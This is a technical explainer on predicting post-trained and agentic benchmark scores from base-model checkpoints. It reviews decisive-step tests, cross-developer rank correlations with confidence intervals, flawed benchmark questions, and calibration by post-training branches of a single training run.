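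If the base score is zero, or no better than chance, none of these scales can recover the missing information, so the analyst needs another measurement of the checkpoint.

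## Predicting post-trained scores from other models

When a checkpoint scores zero on agentic tasks, an analyst can use other developers' models to find something else to measure. Many developers release both a base model and its post-trained version. The analyst can measure something on each base model, such as bits per byte on correct repairs, and check how well it predicts the post-trained model's score. If the relation is close, the analyst takes the same measurement on the unfinished checkpoint. The best measurements rank finished coding agents almost correctly. Predicting the agents' scores is harder because scores also depend on post-training, which differs between developers.

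### Three tests at the decisive step

Yu and colleagues studied ten pairs of models from seven developers. They took successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 and found each run's *decisive step*, the first action after which the task's tests pass. In the date example, an agent might first add a 29 February to every fourth year. The tests still fail because 1900 was not a leap year. The decisive step is the agent's next edit, which handles century years and makes the tests pass.

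Each test shows the base model everything that happened before the decisive step.

The *BPB test* measures the probability the base model assigns to the decisive action. It counts the explanation, the tool name and the arguments, but not the brackets and labels around them, whose probability mostly reflects familiarity with the format. When Yu and colleagues averaged BPB over every step of a run instead of scoring only the decisive one, the rank correlation with post-trained scores fell from 0.964 to 0.915. They argue that agreement on the other steps mainly shows how well a model imitates the agent that made the run.

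The *patch-choice test* is a multiple-choice question whose options are the decisive edit and three edits that other models proposed at the same point but that fail the tests. One of the failing edits might treat 2000 as a non-leap year. Unlike BPB, this directly tests whether the model can tell a correct edit from a nearly correct one. The base model sees all four options and may reason for up to 1,000 tokens before choosing a letter. Each question appears four times, with every option under each letter once, so that a preference for one letter cancels out.

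In the *continuation test*, the base model takes over the run just before the decisive step and has up to three steps to make the tests pass. Any correct repair counts, and each model gets up to 32 attempts per run. Technical faults can distort this test badly. One model scored zero because the servers were overloaded and requests that received no reply looked like failed attempts. It scored 34.7% in a clean rerun.

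The table gives results on runs from DeepSWE, a set of software tasks separate from SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Base: patch choice | Base: continuation, 32 attempts | Finished: SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.3% | 45.8% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.2% | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Hy3 | 50.8% | 26.7% | 78.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.5% | 21.7% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 46.1% | 26.7% | 70.7% |
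| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.8% | 25.0% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-Super | 41.2% | 14.2% | 60.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 35.6% | 10.8% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 34.8% | 10.8% | 52.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 28.7% | 2.5% | 38.8% |

Both tests distinguish between models that score zero on whole tasks, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-Nano. But Nano's patch-choice score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so that test could hardly distinguish a weaker model from Nano.

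### How certain the rankings are

The rank correlation here is Spearman's ρ. For *n* models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's rank on the base test and its rank after post-training. For the BPB test, ρ = 0.964 means that Σd² is 6, which is what three separate swaps between neighbouring models would produce.

With only ten models, chance can shift the correlation considerably. An approximate 95% interval comes from converting ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back. For ρ = 0.964 and n = 10, z is 2.00 and the margin is 0.74. The limits of 1.26 and 2.74 convert back to correlations of 0.85 and 0.99.

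| Measurement on the base model | ρ with finished score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BPB test | 0.964 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Continuation test, 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Patch-choice test | 0.867 | 0.52 to 0.97 |
| RepoBench (completing code with context from other files) | 0.830 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| HumanEval (writing short functions) | −0.394 | −0.82 to 0.31 |

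There is strong evidence that the BPB test ranks these models better than HumanEval does, but much weaker evidence that it beats RepoBench, since the two intervals overlap over most of the BPB test's range. A direct comparison on the same ten models could be more precise than comparing the intervals, but Yu and colleagues give no intervals and treat their coefficients as descriptive.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table implies. Three of the ten models come from NVIDIA and two from DeepSeek, so they are not ten independent cases. The researchers also compared several ways of scoring each test on these same models, which favours whichever method happens to fit them. The post-trained scores are uncertain too, since a score near 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The top three post-trained models are within 2.6 points of each other, so even a perfect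 measure of the base models might not reproduce the reported order of the post-trained ones.

The source of the runs also affects the result. With runs from SWE-Pro, another software benchmark, the BPB test kept a correlation of 0.96, but the patch-choice test's correlation fell to 0.61. The BPB test on DeepSWE runs had a correlation of only 0.833 with finished scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers command-line work more broadly, while the continuation test reached 0.930. Kimi-K2 ranked fourth of the ten on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, so no single ranking of base models can match both benchmarks.

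Ordinary coding tests may do worse partly because the base models' scores are close together. Scores on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, ranged from 67% to 86%, while the finished models' SWE-bench scores ranged from 39% to 81%. MBPP's correlation with the finished models' scores was 0.091. *APTBench* had reported a similar problem in 2025 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Six base models scored between 86% and 88% on it, but their finished versions differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

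### Strong correlations from faulty questions

*APTBench* turns agents' work into questions that a base model can answer without operating a scaffold. In the software questions, the model has to choose a setup plan, find the faulty lines, pick a repair or write the next command. Other questions cover *deep research*, in which an agent searches the web and writes an answer or a report. The correct answers mostly come from successful runs and human-written documents. A language model creates many of the wrong options by damaging the correct one, for example by removing or reordering steps in a plan.

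Yu and colleagues later audited 1,682 of the software questions and judged 727 of them (43.2%) invalid because the marked answer was wrong or another option was equally right. In one question, options A and C were both "I need to run the script again", but only A earned credit. The researchers were proposing a rival test, and they used automated review with a rubric that AI agents had helped write, but duplicated options are a clear defect.

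Even so, when they ran *APTBench* on their ten base models, its software average had a correlation of 0.879 with finished SWE-bench scores.

| Part of the test | Share of questions judged invalid | ρ with finished SWE-bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Handling setup errors | 90.5% | 0.770 |
| Choosing a repair | 27.2% | 0.830 |
| Choosing a test that exposes the bug | 42.5% | 0.316 |
| Software average | not given | 0.879 |
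| Deep research average | not audited | 0.903 |

An invalid question can still help distinguish strong models from weak ones. If two of four options are right, a strong model is more likely to reject the other two. But the deep research average predicted software repair success slightly better than the software average did. The highest correlation, 0.988, came from word overlap between the models' answers and reference answers to research questions in Chinese. This measure involves no code, yet its correlation is higher than the BPB test's 0.964. With 21 results from ten models, a few coefficients will be high partly by luck. These questions probably also measure a general ability that helps with many tasks.

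That may be good enough for ranking a varied set of models, but it becomes a problem when one skill changes and the others do not. If a developer adds a month of agent transcripts to pretraining, scores on a test of Chinese research summaries may barely change while the model's potential as a coding agent rises. A test with valid software questions is more likely to detect the change.

*APTBench* also shows how one format failure can reverse a ranking. The base version of GLM-4.5 averaged 40.3% on the software questions, below the smaller GLM-4.5-Air at 41.9%. But GLM-4.5 scored 0% on writing the next command in a bug repair, where GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. A zero there suggests a problem with the output format. If GLM-4.5 had matched GLM-4.5-Air on that task, its average would have been 43.6%, the higher of the two.

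### Recognising good answers before writing them

Open-ended work such as medical advice has no test suite that can identify a decisive step. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead test whether a base model can recognise a good answer. Their method, RuDE, starts with a list of criteria for a task. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion, then a second answer of similar length that fails one to five of them. Another model checks both answers, and the base model must then pick the better one. In a sample of 100 pairs, human reviewers agreed with the automatic labels 92% of the time.

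The reasoning is that post-training makes preferred answers more likely, so a base model that already favours them has less to change. Li and colleagues tested 16 base models and found a Pearson correlation of up to 0.91 between RuDE scores and the models' scores on the corresponding benchmarks after post-training. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. By contrast, the base models' MMLU scores were only weakly related to their performance after post-training on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

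They also gave three base models the same kind of reinforcement learning on HealthBench. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B last, the same order as their RuDE scores of 63.6%, 53.9% and 40.7%. RuDE correctly ranked the 4B model above the 7B model, which is evidence that its score captures more than model size. However, random guessing between two answers would give 50%, and 40.7% on about 1,000 pairs is too far below that to be chance. Something other than poor judgement probably lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score, such as a preference for one answer position or a failure to answer in the expected form. The score is therefore a poor guide to how far that model finished behind the others.

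### From a ranking to a score

Li and colleagues explicitly define their task as ranking base models, but a correction has to predict a model's post-trained score. A method can rank models perfectly and still predict their scores badly, because Spearman's correlation would be unchanged if every post-trained model had scored 20 points lower.

An analyst who looked only at rank correlation would miss a large drop in Gemma-4-26B's score between two benchmarks. Its post-trained version scored 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses the same kind of task in nine programming languages. Despite the 35-point difference, its rank among the ten models only moved from ninth to tenth. The BPB test's rank correlation with the Multilingual scores was 0.976, slightly higher than with the Verified scores.

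Changing the post-training recipe also changes the level of post-trained scores. Yu and colleagues gave three base models identical supervised fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens and tested them in one scaffold with the same settings.

| Base model | Developer's release | Same fine-tuning for all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano | 38.8% | 28.5% | −10.3 |
| Nemotron-Super | 60.5% | 53.1% | −7.4 |
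| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 69.2% | 61.2% | −8.0 |

The models stayed in the same order, but every score was 7 to 10 points below the developer's. As with the two versions of OLMoE Instruct, no function of the base measurement alone could predict both results. The unchanged order is weak evidence by itself, since three models would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. All three tests ordered the base models correctly with runs from SWE-Pro, but the BPB test put one pair in the wrong order with runs from DeepSWE.

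In a second experiment, Qin and colleagues lightly fine-tuned four base models. The models kept the same ranking, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 27 points to 19. The lowest two were only 0.3 points apart before fine-tuning, so their order is weak evidence. Qin and colleagues treat the result as a consistency check, not as proof that their base scores predict a finished model's performance.

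An analyst can still fit a curve that turns a base measurement into a score. For the continuation test, the ten pairs from Yu and colleagues are enough for a rough example. Let *x* be a base model's success rate with 32 attempts and *p* its finished SWE-bench score. A straight-line fit in log-odds gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) ≈ 1.55 + 0.58 × ln(x/(1 − x))

Such a fit can be tested by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the line to the other nine and predicting the missing score. The average error is 3.1 points, and the largest is 7.3, for Nemotron-Nano. A straight line in percentage points has an average error of 5.7 points and a largest error of 13.3. Guessing the average of the other nine finished scores gives an average error of 12.0 points. So, at least for public releases like these, the continuation test helps predict the level of the finished scores as well as the order of the models.

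Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, set out to predict levels from the start. They selected 100 questions from 19 cheap benchmarks and fitted a weighted sum of a model's results on those questions to its score as an agent. Their data came from 14 finished models, all tested as agents in the same scaffold. Leaving out one model at a time gave these results:

| Agentic benchmark | Average error, points | ρ between predicted and actual scores |
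|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.12 | 0.89 |

The prediction with the smallest error ranked the models least accurately. This can happen when the finished scores are close together, because a guess near the average is then never far off. The Pearson correlation on SWE-bench Verified was 0.61. Even after the best straight-line adjustment, the errors of predictions with that correlation have a spread of √(1 − 0.61²), or 79%, of the spread in the scores. An average error of 2 points therefore makes the predictions look more accurate than they are.

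*PACE* also shows how easily a small set of models can produce a false fit. Song and colleagues had more than 44,000 candidate questions but only 14 models. Lasso, a standard regression method that selects its own inputs, reproduced all 14 SWE-bench Verified scores with an error of 0.00 points. On models left out of the fit, its average error was 2.82 points and its rank correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.15. Their own method reduces this problem by choosing questions separately from the regression. But 63 of the 100 questions it chose for SWE-bench Verified came from tests of visual puzzles and web pages, although the target involves only text and code. They explain that these questions separate the 14 models most sharply, but there is little reason to expect them to track progress within a training run.

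Song and colleagues suggest using the method to monitor checkpoints, but they warn that errors may grow for models unlike the 14 in the fit. A base checkpoint is very different from those models, which had all learned to follow instructions and answer in a requested format. It could lose points on the selected questions by failing to do either, and the fit included no models with that problem. An analyst would need to refit the predictor with base-model scores as inputs before using it mid-run.

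### What other models can tell about one unfinished run

Comparisons across developers are most useful when the direct base score is zero. A checkpoint that solves no whole tasks but succeeds on 40% of the continuations resembles base models whose finished versions scored near 80%, while one that succeeds on 2.5% resembles Nemotron-Nano. These estimates are rough, but they are much more informative than the direct score, which is zero for both checkpoints.

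The estimate assumes that the new model's post-training is about as good as that of the public releases. For a new model that succeeds on 25% of continuations, the fitted curve predicts a post-trained score of 71%, with an approximate 95% prediction interval of 63% to 79%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has that base score and reached 61.2% after the shared fine-tuning, just below the interval. If a developer's post-training is better than that of the public releases, the estimate could be too low, which is the more dangerous error when the score measures a hazardous capability.

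The curve's slope may also exaggerate how much a better base model helps when the recipe stays fixed. Developers who are good at pretraining may be good at post-training too, in which case part of the difference between a weak and a strong finished model would come from the recipe. There was no sign of this in the shared fine-tuning, though it covered only three models. Qwen finished 33 points above Nano with the same recipe and 30 points above it with their developers' own recipes.

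This method can't reliably detect small differences between checkpoints. Suppose a checkpoint's continuation score rises from 25% to 28% over a week of training. The curve predicts a gain of about 2 points in the finished score, much less than the 8-point margin on either side of the prediction. The 3-point rise may also be noise, because a score of 25% on 120 runs has a standard error of about 4 points. Testing both checkpoints on the same runs would reduce that error, but it would not show whether the curve holds within one training run. The curve may not hold there, because in Luan and colleagues' experiments base scores ordered similar checkpoints from one developer much less reliably than models of very different sizes.

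Which post-trained scores to collect depends on the capability being measured. For software repair, scores from publicly released models are a reasonable target. For hazardous biology or cyberattacks, released models may refuse, so the analyst needs scores from helpful-only versions of all the models in the comparison. Few outsiders can obtain these versions from closed developers.

One finished model from the developer's own recipe can correct much of the error in level. Before any adjustment, the fitted curve overestimates the scores of the three models with shared fine-tuning by 7.5, 9.2 and 10.1 points. If the analyst shifts the curve in log-odds to match Nemotron-Nano's 28.5%, it predicts 54% for Nemotron-Super and 64% for Qwen, whose actual scores are 53.1% and 61.2%. Whichever of the three models sets the shift, the predictions for the other two are within 3 points of their actual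 scores. This test favours the method, because the public scores of all three models helped to fit the curve. The result still suggests using other developers' models to estimate the curve's shape and post-trained checkpoints from the developer's own run to set its level.

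## Calibrating a correction inside the same training run

A developer can estimate the gap from its own unfinished model instead of relying on other companies' models and recipes. While the main run continues, it can copy several checkpoints, give each copy the same short post-training, and compare the scores before and after. A curve fitted to these pairs then converts a later checkpoint's base score into an estimate of its post-trained score. This has worked quite well in small models, but adding a fixed number of points to the base score has not, because the gap changes during pretraining.

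### Branching a run

Each copy is a *branch* of the run, and it usually needs some preparation before post-training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, stays high for most of pretraining and falls only towards the end. A copy from the middle of the run therefore scores lower than it would if its learning rate had been lowered first. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) handled this in a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model by training each of 14 branches on another 5 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. Together the branches used 70 billion extra tokens before any post-training, or 35% of the 200 billion in the main run. Five branches would have used 25 billion, or 12.5%.

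The developer then applies one recipe to every branch, with the same data, amount of training, scaffold and test settings. If the recipe changes between branches, the curve will mix the effect of that change with the effect of pretraining.

### How the gap begins

Two studies from 2024 show roughly what the early part of the curve looks like. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of the open model OLMo-1B on tasks such as summarising an article or judging whether one sentence follows from another. On tasks the base model had learned in pretraining, fine-tuning added less than 5 points on average at every checkpoint. On the other tasks, the base score stayed flat for the whole run, but the average gain from fine-tuning grew from 6 points at step 1,000 to 15 at step 18,000 and 29 at step 342,000. It then stayed between 26 and 30 points until the end of the run.

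A developer who measured the gap at step 18,000 and assumed it was constant would have predicted only half of the eventual gain. With a measurement at step 342,000 or later, the same assumption would have been wrong by little more than 2 points. There are no averages for the steps in between, so the gain could have levelled off anywhere in that range.

The model improved during training even though its base scores stayed flat. On the sentence-judging task, which has three possible answers, the final base checkpoint scored 33%, the same as guessing, while its fine-tuned version scored 79%. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones even though their base scores were equal.

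Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, put a similar pattern into an equation. They wanted to know when base models that still score at chance would start to do better. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA-3B on different numbers of examples and fitted

score = F + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss, which falls during the run. F is the floor score, E is the loss at which scores start to rise above the floor, and A is how fast they rise afterwards. Scores for fine-tuned copies started to rise at a higher loss, and so earlier in the run. Fine-tuning on more examples moved that point earlier still.

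With the same A and F before and after fine-tuning, the equation implies that the gap starts at zero, grows as loss falls, and then stays constant. Suppose A is 100 points per unit of loss, and the base model leaves the floor at a loss of 1.8 and the fine-tuned copies at 2.0. At a loss of 2.1, both are on the floor and the gap is zero. At 1.9, the fine-tuned copy is 10 points above the floor and the base model is still on it. At 1.7, the fine-tuned copy is 30 points above the floor and the base model is 10 points above it. The gap stays at 20 points from then on, at least until the scores get close to 100%.

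While the base score is at the floor, the gap may still be growing, so an early branch gives something closer to a minimum than an estimate. A very short fine-tuning run can also leave a branch at the floor when a longer one would have raised its score. Fine-tuning can cause the opposite error by raising the floor slightly without teaching the skill. Snell and colleagues note that always giving the most common answer from the training set scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

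To check the equation, Snell and colleagues fitted it to 3B checkpoints alone and compared the predictions with larger models. The predicted loss at which base models start to score above the floor was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests. The method worked from models with up to 4.3 times less training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only about 2 times less on the other two tests. They also warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

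Reinforcement learning (RL) can fail on an early branch. Bansal and colleagues used it to raise a 1-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion of its 50 billion pretraining tokens. On some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, certain random seeds did not improve at all, and the reported scores come from the seeds that did. A developer who ran one seed per branch could have recorded a gap of either zero or 16 points at nearly the same stage. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar threshold for pretraining exposure. RL failed in contexts that pretraining had barely covered, but generalised well once exposure passed about 1%.

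### Five branches of a small model

Later in a run, the gap can shrink. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a 2.5-billion-parameter model that Meta built to run on phones and laptops. They applied the same two stages of SFT to five checkpoints, three from pretraining and two from mid-training. MATH-500 is the only test with scores from both before and after SFT, and the table shows the results of the first stage.

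| Checkpoint | Base | After SFT | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 steps | 22.4% | 77.4% | 55.0 | 2.47 |
| 400,000 steps | 28.4% | 81.4% | 53.0 | 2.40 |
| 600,000 steps | 31.6% | 83.4% | 51.8 | 2.39 |
| Mid-training, phase 1 | 37.2% | 86.2% | 49.0 | 2.36 |
| Mid-training, phase 2 | 45.0% | 88.6% | 43.6 | 2.25 |

The gap fell by 11 points but hardly changed in log-odds. An analyst with only the first two branches could have averaged their log-odds gaps and predicted the other three scores.

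| Checkpoint | Actual score | Constant gap in points | Constant gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 steps | 83.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Mid-training, phase 1 | 86.2% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| Mid-training, phase 2 | 88.6% | 99.0% | 90.3% |

The constant in log-odds missed by 0.7, 0.9 and 1.7 points, about what chance variation on 500 problems would produce. The constant in points missed by 2.2, 5.0 and 10.4 points. That is worse than ignoring the base scores and repeating the last measured score of 81.4%, which would have missed by 2.0, 4.8 and 7.2 points.

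This is the best result so far for a constant correction, which stayed accurate even though mid-training changed the data mix, a change that can easily invalidate a correction. But the result comes from one test on one small model. After the second SFT stage, the gaps varied more, from 2.4 to 3.0 in log-odds, and the same procedure would have missed by 1.0, 0.7 and 3.0 points. A constant correction in points rather than log-odds would have predicted 105% for the last checkpoint.

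### A predictor with 21 inputs

The log-odds method needs a base score above the floor, and base models often score at the floor on agentic tests. For tool use, Zhao and colleagues built a "readiness predictor" from other measurements. They took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps (about 100 billion tokens), gave each one the same post-training and measured its score on BFCL, a benchmark of function calling and tool use. The predictor estimates that score from the base checkpoint's zero-shot scores on 20 ordinary tests and its sampling lift, which is pass@16 minus pass@1. They fitted it to checkpoints from before step 500,000 and tested it on later ones.

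The predictor is a *ridge regression*, a weighted sum of the inputs. If pₜ is the post-trained score of checkpoint t and xₜᵢ is its i-th input, the fit chooses an intercept a and weights wᵢ that minimise

Σₜ (pₜ − a − Σᵢ wᵢxₜᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the balance. The second term is essential here because the fit had to find 21 weights from about nine checkpoints (there are nine multiples of 50,000 below 500,000). Ordinary regression could match nine scores exactly in infinitely many ways, even with meaningless inputs. The penalty selects a single, steadier solution, but it can't supply the missing information.

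Zhao and colleagues report that the predictions tracked the later scores, but they don't say how large the errors were. If that run lasted 600,000 steps, like their main one, only three checkpoints were left for the test. Most base scores rise throughout pretraining, so a predictor that had learned only that later checkpoints score higher might have tracked those three as well.

A straight trend line is therefore a useful baseline. Extending the post-trained BFCL scores at steps 200,000 and 400,000 to step 600,000 gives 35.8% after the first SFT stage and 42.5% after both. The actual scores were 34.0% and 46.8%. To be worth using, a predictor should have errors smaller than about 2 and 4 points, respectively.

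The average of the base scores could keep rising while the post-trained tool-use score stalled, so adding any fixed gap to that average would have predicted gains that did not occur. The predictor can reflect a stall because it weights each test separately. The four coding tests received 37.7% of the total weight, about twice the 19% they would get if all 21 inputs were weighted equally. Zhao and colleagues suggest that code resembles tool use because both require exact structure and produce something a computer can execute.

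This result is compatible with the comparison of ten developers' models, in which base scores on HumanEval correlated negatively with finished scores on SWE-bench Verified. Base models from different developers differ in how much instruction data they have seen and how well they handle a prompt, and these differences can affect scores more than a small difference in coding skill does. They matter much less within one run. Still, the 37.7% describes an association in about nine data points, and ridge regression tends to share weight among inputs that rise together. Refitting the predictor with each checkpoint left out in turn would show how stable the figure is.

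Sampling lift is ambiguous as an input, because a small lift can mean either that the model can hardly solve the problems or that it already solves them reliably. Pass@1 distinguishes the two cases. If a model solves a problem with probability *q* per attempt, its lift on that problem is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁶ − *q*. This is 1.5 points when *q* is 0.1%, peaks at 78 points when *q* is about 17%, and falls to 10 points when *q* is 90%.

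In the MobileLLM-R2 experiments, pass@1 kept improving late in pretraining while pass@16 levelled off or declined. The lift shrank, and post-training gained little from further pretraining over the same period. Zhao and colleagues conclude that there was less solvable material left for post-training to draw out. This assumes that repeated sampling roughly marks the limit of what post-training can reach. They use the predictor to decide when more pretraining is no longer worthwhile, which requires detecting a plateau. That is easier than predicting the score accurately.

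### Returns on reinforcement learning

The gap also depends on how much RL the developer does. Shen and colleagues studied this in chess, where a program can check every answer and small models make many runs practical. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them on puzzles with written-out lines of possible moves. Finally, they applied RL, rewarding the model only if it played every move of the solution. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, at four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

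For each combination they fitted a straight line to the share of medium-hard puzzles that the model solved in one attempt:

R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ operations, and R_ref is the line's score at C_ref. B is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. If R_ref is 30% and B is 5 points, the line gives 25% at 10¹⁹ operations and 20% at 10¹⁸. The true curve is probably S-shaped and must flatten eventually, but most of the runs ended before it flattened, so the line describes only the part of the curve they covered.

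For these models, pretraining loss predicted R_ref better than it predicted scores before RL. An exponential curve in the loss explained 98% of the variance in R_ref, while a similar curve explained only 70% of the variance in scores before RL. Part of the difference may be statistical, because R_ref is a point on a fitted line, which averages out noise that a single measured score contains. Still, the result suggests that a developer should record each branch's loss as well as its base score, and try both as inputs.

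The slope B grew with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84 on a logarithmic scale. Across several versions of the fit, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to B, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4. Bansal and colleagues also found that size had little effect. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on competition mathematics than their 1-billion-parameter model both before and after RL, but did not gain more from RL.

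If B grows during the run, a constant gap in points can't be right. For a branch with score R₀ before RL, the gain is R(C) − R₀, which rises by B with every tenfold increase in C. Two branches with different slopes can therefore have the same gain at no more than one RL budget. Suppose an early branch has a slope of 4 points and a late one has a slope of 6, and both gain 10 points from 10¹⁸ operations of RL. With 10²⁰ operations, they gain 18 and 22. A developer who calibrated with the shorter RL run would see no difference between the branches and would underestimate the late branch's gain from the longer run.

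This error grows the further ahead the developer predicts. From the middle of a run to its end, the number of tokens doubles, which by these fits adds only about half a point to B. From a tenth of the way through to the end, the number of tokens grows tenfold and B rises by 1.7 points, which adds 3.4 points of score over a hundredfold increase in RL compute. These figures cover only the change in slope, and the gain at the starting budget may change as well.

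Some of the growth in B may come from measuring scores in percentage points rather than log-odds. The same gain in log-odds adds more points to a score of 15% than to one of 5%, so better-pretrained models would show steeper slopes in points even if RL improved them all equally in log-odds. The 200- and 680-million-parameter models had small slopes on the easiest puzzles, where they were close to the top of their range, which fits this explanation. It would also reconcile the chess results with MobileLLM-R2, whose gap in points shrank on a test where its finished scores were already high. Refitting the chess runs in log-odds would show whether B still grows.

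Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, using its 14 branches from between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Each branch received one pass of SFT on about 860,000 worked solutions, followed by up to 3,000 steps of RL. Branches with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope of this relationship again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. This is the closest published match to the mid-run problem, because all the branches come from a single run. The researchers treat it as a qualitative case study, so the chess results are better evidence on accuracy.

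| Chess runs left out of the fit | Typical error, points |
|---|---|
| One run at a time, with its pretraining loss known | 1.0 |
| One run at a time, with its loss forecast from size and tokens | 1.9 |
| All runs of one size, averaged over the four sizes | 2.4 |
| All runs of the largest size | 4.8 |
| Four runs at two new sizes, with loss forecast | 2.3 |

The errors are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large misses. They are small when the left-out run lies within the range of the others and much larger when it lies outside it. For the larger of the two new sizes, 410 million parameters, the law's estimate of R_ref was 2 to 3 points too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety estimate. The law also described the course of individual runs poorly. With a forecast loss, its predictions for the typical run fitted worse than a flat line at that run's average. Shen and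 colleagues attribute this to runs whose scores changed so little that even a small error was large by comparison.

None of these tests left out the later checkpoints and kept the earlier ones, which are all that someone forecasting mid-run has. The error for the largest size is probably a better guide to the accuracy of such a forecast than the error for a single left-out run.

### Moves that were nearly absent before RL

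The chess experiments also show that a developer who measures base checkpoints without training them can miss capabilities that RL would bring out. Shen and colleagues tracked the probability that a 50-million-parameter model gave each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already in the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three.

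In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves but still gave little to the right one. Over 750 steps of RL, the right move became the most probable.

A handful of samples from the base checkpoint would almost never have included that move, so sampling lift would have shown no potential on the puzzle. Post-training a branch measures the result of training directly. But RL did not find the right move on every puzzle. On hard puzzles it also strengthened wrong moves more often, and for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL. So a developer can't infer from a skill's absence in the samples whether it will appear after training.

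### Choosing the branches and the recipe

A correction fitted to only a few branches should have very few parameters. Five branches can support a single gap in log-odds, and perhaps a second parameter that lets the gap change with the logarithm of the token count. The developer should fit these to the earlier branches and test them on the latest, because a random split would test interpolation rather than extrapolation. The correction should also predict better than both repeating the last post-trained score and extending the trend in those scores. The developer needs to run early branches with several random seeds and should report the failures as well as the successes.

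The short recipe must include training data for the capability it is meant to predict. When Zhao and colleagues trained their model only on long written reasoning, it scored 90.8% on MATH-500 and 0.0% on SWE-bench Verified. When they trained it only on agent transcripts, it scored 30.0% on MATH-500 and 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified. With both kinds of data, it scored 91.2% and 27.0%. Branches trained only on reasoning data would have scored zero as coding agents throughout the run, even if the checkpoints improved.

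A short recipe can also fail to show progress that a longer one reveals. Between pretraining steps 400,000 and 600,000, the BFCL score measured after the first SFT stage rose by only 1.3 points, but the score after both stages rose by 5.7. A developer who ran only the first stage might have concluded that pretraining had stopped helping.

Running the longer recipe on a single branch corrects much of the difference in level. At step 200,000, the second SFT stage raised the BFCL score from 29.6% to 39.7%. Applying the same rise in log-odds to the other four checkpoints' scores predicts their results after both stages to within about 2 points. On MATH-500, the same method is off by up to about 3 points.

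The developer has to measure this difference separately for each test. After the two SFT stages, the finished MobileLLM-R2 went through a third stage that none of the five branches had, in which it learned from a stronger model's corrections to its own outputs. The third stage added 2.5 points on BFCL, 5.9 on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

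## Changes during training that invalidate a correction

A correction fitted to early branches assumes that post-training will add as much to later checkpoints as it added to those branches. This can stop being true, even if the base score looks normal, when the pretraining data change or come to resemble the test, when the learning rate falls, when the run goes on very long, or when the developer changes the post-training recipe.

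### New data in the middle of a run

Qin and colleagues used their adapted scaffold to test nine checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, taken across five stages of pretraining their own 30-billion-parameter model.

| Stage | What changed | Longest text in training, tokens | Pass@1 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falling learning rate, questions and instructions | 8,000 | 10.15% |
| 3 | First agent transcripts | 32,000 | 27.30% |
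| 4 | Longer texts | 128,000 | 29.95% |
| 5 | Longer texts | 256,000 | 30.65% |

In stage 2, the model mostly learned to operate the scaffold. The share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%, and the share of steps the scaffold could read rose from 88.81% to 99.41%. At the end of the stage, only 36% of runs produced a usable repair, and about 28% of those repairs were correct. In stage 3, formatting had little room left to improve, but the share of runs that produced a usable repair rose to 64%, and about 43% of those repairs were correct.

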